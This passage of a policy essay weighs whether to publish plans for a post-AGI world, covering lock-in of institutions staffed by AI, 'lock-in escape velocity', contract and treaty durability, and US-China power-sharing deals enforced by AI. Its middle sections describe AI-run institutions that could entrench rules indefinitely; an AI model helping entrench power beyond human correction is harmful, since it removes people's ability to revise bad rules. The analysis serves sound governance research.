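If adoption were ten times as likely, the expected benefit and harm would both grow, but the plan would still be worth publishing. Publishing it would do more harm than good if its chance of displacing something better doubled. With the other starting values unchanged, the plan is worth publishing as long as that chance is below one in three.

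That chance is also the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on what governments would have done without the plan. If a ministry would otherwise have improvised a law in three weeks, even a mediocre draft may displace nothing of value. The same draft could do real damage if officials could have waited a few years for a much better design. Plans for life after AGI may have little to displace at present. MacAskill, who now works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a worked-out vision of how people and AI would live together. He said that he, a moral philosopher, had "no clue what that good society looks like".

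Writers can make entrenchment less likely by including an expiry date, and can usually limit the loss by narrowing the plan. If they state their assumptions, officials who find the draft twenty years later have a better chance of noticing which ones have failed.

Both formulas leave out effects that don't depend on adoption. Critics of a bad draft may learn something that improves the next one. The draft may also give outsiders a false idea of the whole field, as Leicht complained about early superintelligence policies. When a plan has at most a 2% chance of adoption, these effects could easily be larger than everything in the table. The harm formula also leaves out damage from rules that governments later revise, such as the seabed mining terms that deterred the United States from joining the Law of the Sea Convention.

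### Whether AGI would make institutions last longer

All the measured survival rates come from institutions run by people. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that these rates may be a poor guide to the future. They list the usual reasons governments have fallen. Foreigners invade, as happened to the Aztec empire and to Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years. Leaders die and their successors want something else, new technologies spread new values, or soldiers and police stop obeying.

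An institution staffed by AI systems could avoid most of this. AI systems don't age, and if they shared the institution's goals, they would have no reason to join a coup. The institution could keep copies of its software in many places, so only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would destroy them all. If it stored several copies of its goals, the chance of random damage altering most of them would fall exponentially with the number of copies.

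Besides the danger of random damage, an AI system's goals might gradually change as it keeps learning. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest restarting an unaltered early version whenever a hard question comes up, as if American judges could ask James Madison what he had meant. The institution could brief many copies of that version in different ways and have them discuss the answer or vote.

This would raise both the chance of entrenchment and the loss from a bad rule. But it would require a reliable way to give AI systems a chosen set of goals, which nobody has yet. To last for millions of years, the institution would also need overwhelming military and economic power, or the agreement of most of those who had it. Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that such institutions are feasible, and they are less sure about preventing drift than about storing information. They also cite an analysis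 by Anders Sandberg that weakens part of their case. It found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged, so something other than death seems to end most dictatorships.

None of this makes an outsider's draft more likely to be adopted. It applies to the few texts that reach whoever controls the most powerful AI. AGI would also preserve a good text if they adopted one, so greater durability raises both the possible gain and the possible loss. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether people could still add a good rule later. Filling a gap in the rules would probably be easier than removing a bad rule that AI systems were enforcing, but only if no one else had filled the gap first.

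### How a short hold on power could become a long one

An institution could become entrenched even if it wasn't originally built to last. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and the twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

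If each period is twice as long as the one before and the leaders have a 90% chance of keeping power through each, they have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, which would take more than 10,000 years. With a constant 10% risk per period, they would still lose power eventually. But if the risk halved each period, from 10% to 5% and so on, they would have about an 81% chance of never losing it. These figures assume that the periods keep doubling, which no government has come close to achieving. International organisations fit this pattern only faintly, becoming less likely to end after their first few decades.

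Rules could build up in the same way. MacAskill suggests that governments might first agree on a few minimal norms, and that these could lead to much more thorough ones. If so, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to build a permanent institution, and a modest early rule could matter more than it appears to.

MacAskill thinks rules written now could last, even though history has been in constant flux, because the causes of past upheaval, such as death, invention and foreign rivals, could stop operating. He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always leaves the ball in a slot. The comparison explains why past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it doesn't establish that politics can settle into a stable state. That part of the argument depends on the technologies Finnveden and his co-authors describe.

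In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) also imagines a hopeful version, in which the leading country pauses AI development for one month without losing its lead. Its leaders might then decide they need another month, and later several more. Similarly, a world convention could write a constitution that lasts one year and then renegotiate it. Each decision would draw on better information than the last.

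Readers raised two problems. Jacob Watts pointed out that a series of ever longer constitutions could also describe a world gradually becoming locked in. Another reader thought that opponents would see a short pause as the start of an indefinite one and fight it from the beginning. That fear would have some basis, since MacAskill hopes that a short pause could lead to a longer one.

Temporary terms are still a sensible precaution, and governments already use them. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found in a random sample of agreements that states set end dates more often when they are less certain of the future. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* says a major new institution should end unless governments vote to reauthorise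 it, and gives Intelsat, the American-led satellite network, as an example.

An end date helps only if legislators can realistically vote to let the law expire. Congress made most of the PATRIOT Act's temporary sections permanent. Legislators might find it just as hard to let an AI agency lapse after ten years, once it had built up staff and powers and companies had come to depend on it.

### Why early agreements might not survive

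AGI could also shorten the life of agreements made before it. In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report written before his windfall clause, O'Keefe gives three reasons such agreements would be hard to write. The parties don't know which of the possible futures will happen. They also don't know what all the possible futures are, just as someone who doesn't know how many sides a die has can't say whether it could roll a seven. And even a future they correctly predict may be so unfamiliar that they can't tell what they would want in it. A fast transition would make these problems worse by leaving less time to adjust.

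Parties who don't know which of several futures will happen can write a separate term for each, but they can't write terms for futures nobody has thought of. If one of those happens, the agreement may become irrelevant or incoherent, or bind people to something they would never have accepted. O'Keefe gives the example of a business that had rented a neon sign for years and then found that wartime lighting restrictions made it useless at night.

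Courts sometimes release people from contracts when circumstances change, but they apply a strict standard. In one of O'Keefe's examples, a shipowner agrees to carry wheat from Texas to Iran for a fixed price. War closes the Suez Canal after the ship has left, making the voyage 3,000 miles longer, but the owner still has to complete it without extra pay.

The bar for treaties is even higher. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw because of changed circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. O'Keefe quotes the legal scholar Detlev Vagts, who knew of no court case in which a state had won with this argument. States with an obsolete treaty therefore usually have to renegotiate it, withdraw under its terms or break it.

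O'Keefe mainly recommends agreeing now on how to make some decisions later. The parties can set a broad standard, promise to renegotiate after certain events, or let an arbitrator settle disputes. For example, a model agreement for oil and gas exploration in Qatar requires both sides to negotiate if a new law changes the company's finances, and to look for a solution that keeps the original economic balance. Provisions like these could preserve a deal's purpose after its literal terms stop making sense.

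But a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige the parties to agree, and courts may refuse to enforce a standard that is too vague. Flexible terms are also risky if one side becomes much stronger, since it can claim that changed circumstances excuse it from obligations it no longer wants to meet. O'Keefe's tools mostly come from commercial law, where a court has authority over both parties, but no such court could compel a country with a decisive lead in AI.

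### Agreements that are possible only early

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals won't be available later, so waiting has a downside even if early agreements are likely to be naive. People can insure a house against lightning only before lightning strikes it. A deal between rivals to share power likewise depends on their uncertainty about the outcome.

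In the paper's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would keep one. Both value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Each would therefore accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, and an equal split would give each of them 5,000.

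If p is the American chance of winning, the United States would need at least 10⁴ᵖ units to accept a deal, and China would need at least 10⁴⁽¹⁻ᵖ⁾. Whatever remains of the 10,000 units is the surplus, which the two can divide by bargaining:

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus from a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 90% | 6,016 |
| 95% | about 3,700 |
| 99% | 879 |

Waiting tends to reduce the surplus. Suppose the odds are even today, but both sides expect one of them to be a 90% favourite within a year. The surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016, whichever side pulls ahead. Both sides will still accept an equal split unless one side's chance rises above about 92%, in which case the favourite will demand more than half.

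The example assumes that both governments agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95% chance of winning, each would demand about 6,300 units, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy them both. The Baruch Plan had a similar problem, since neither the United States nor the Soviet Union feared an arms race enough to compromise.

Forethought also considers private deals. A cautious person could promise part of their wealth in a very rich future in return for a guaranteed minimum in a poor one. Two people who favor different moral theories could agree to give more resources to whoever turns out to be right, as judged by a trusted AI system. These trades also become impossible once everyone knows the outcome.

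People could badly regret such deals. In the 1990s the Russian government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth, and many sold them almost immediately for trivial sums, which left a few insiders very rich. Forethought proposes several safeguards. People might have to show that they understood a deal before entering it. Nobody could commit more than, say, 10% of an eventual claim on future resources. A court or an agreed AI model could later cancel a deal that was clearly misjudged given what the parties could have known at the time. Forethought accepts that no combination of these safeguards would stop every bad deal or allow every good one.

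The safeguards would do little to hold a great power to its promise. A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short version of the paper, objected that parties have often broken deals once they became stronger. The full paper concedes that sanctions and a damaged reputation won't deter a country once it is sure it could take nearly everything.

Forethought suggests several ways around this and is "more hopeful than not" that some mix of them could work. The two countries could grow at the same rate and watch each other, so that neither gained enough of a lead to make cheating worthwhile. Each could put AI systems in charge of retaliating against violations, or they could jointly build an AI-controlled force to police them both. But inspectors might miss a secret programme, and leaders might not trust untested machines with so much power. An enforcer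 strong enough to hold the United States or China to an agreement could also entrench a bad one.

Shorter agreements would reduce that danger. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. The two powers could similarly begin by sharing only what they expected to use within twenty years. But each would know when the agreement ended, and might spend those years competing to be the stronger side at the next negotiation.
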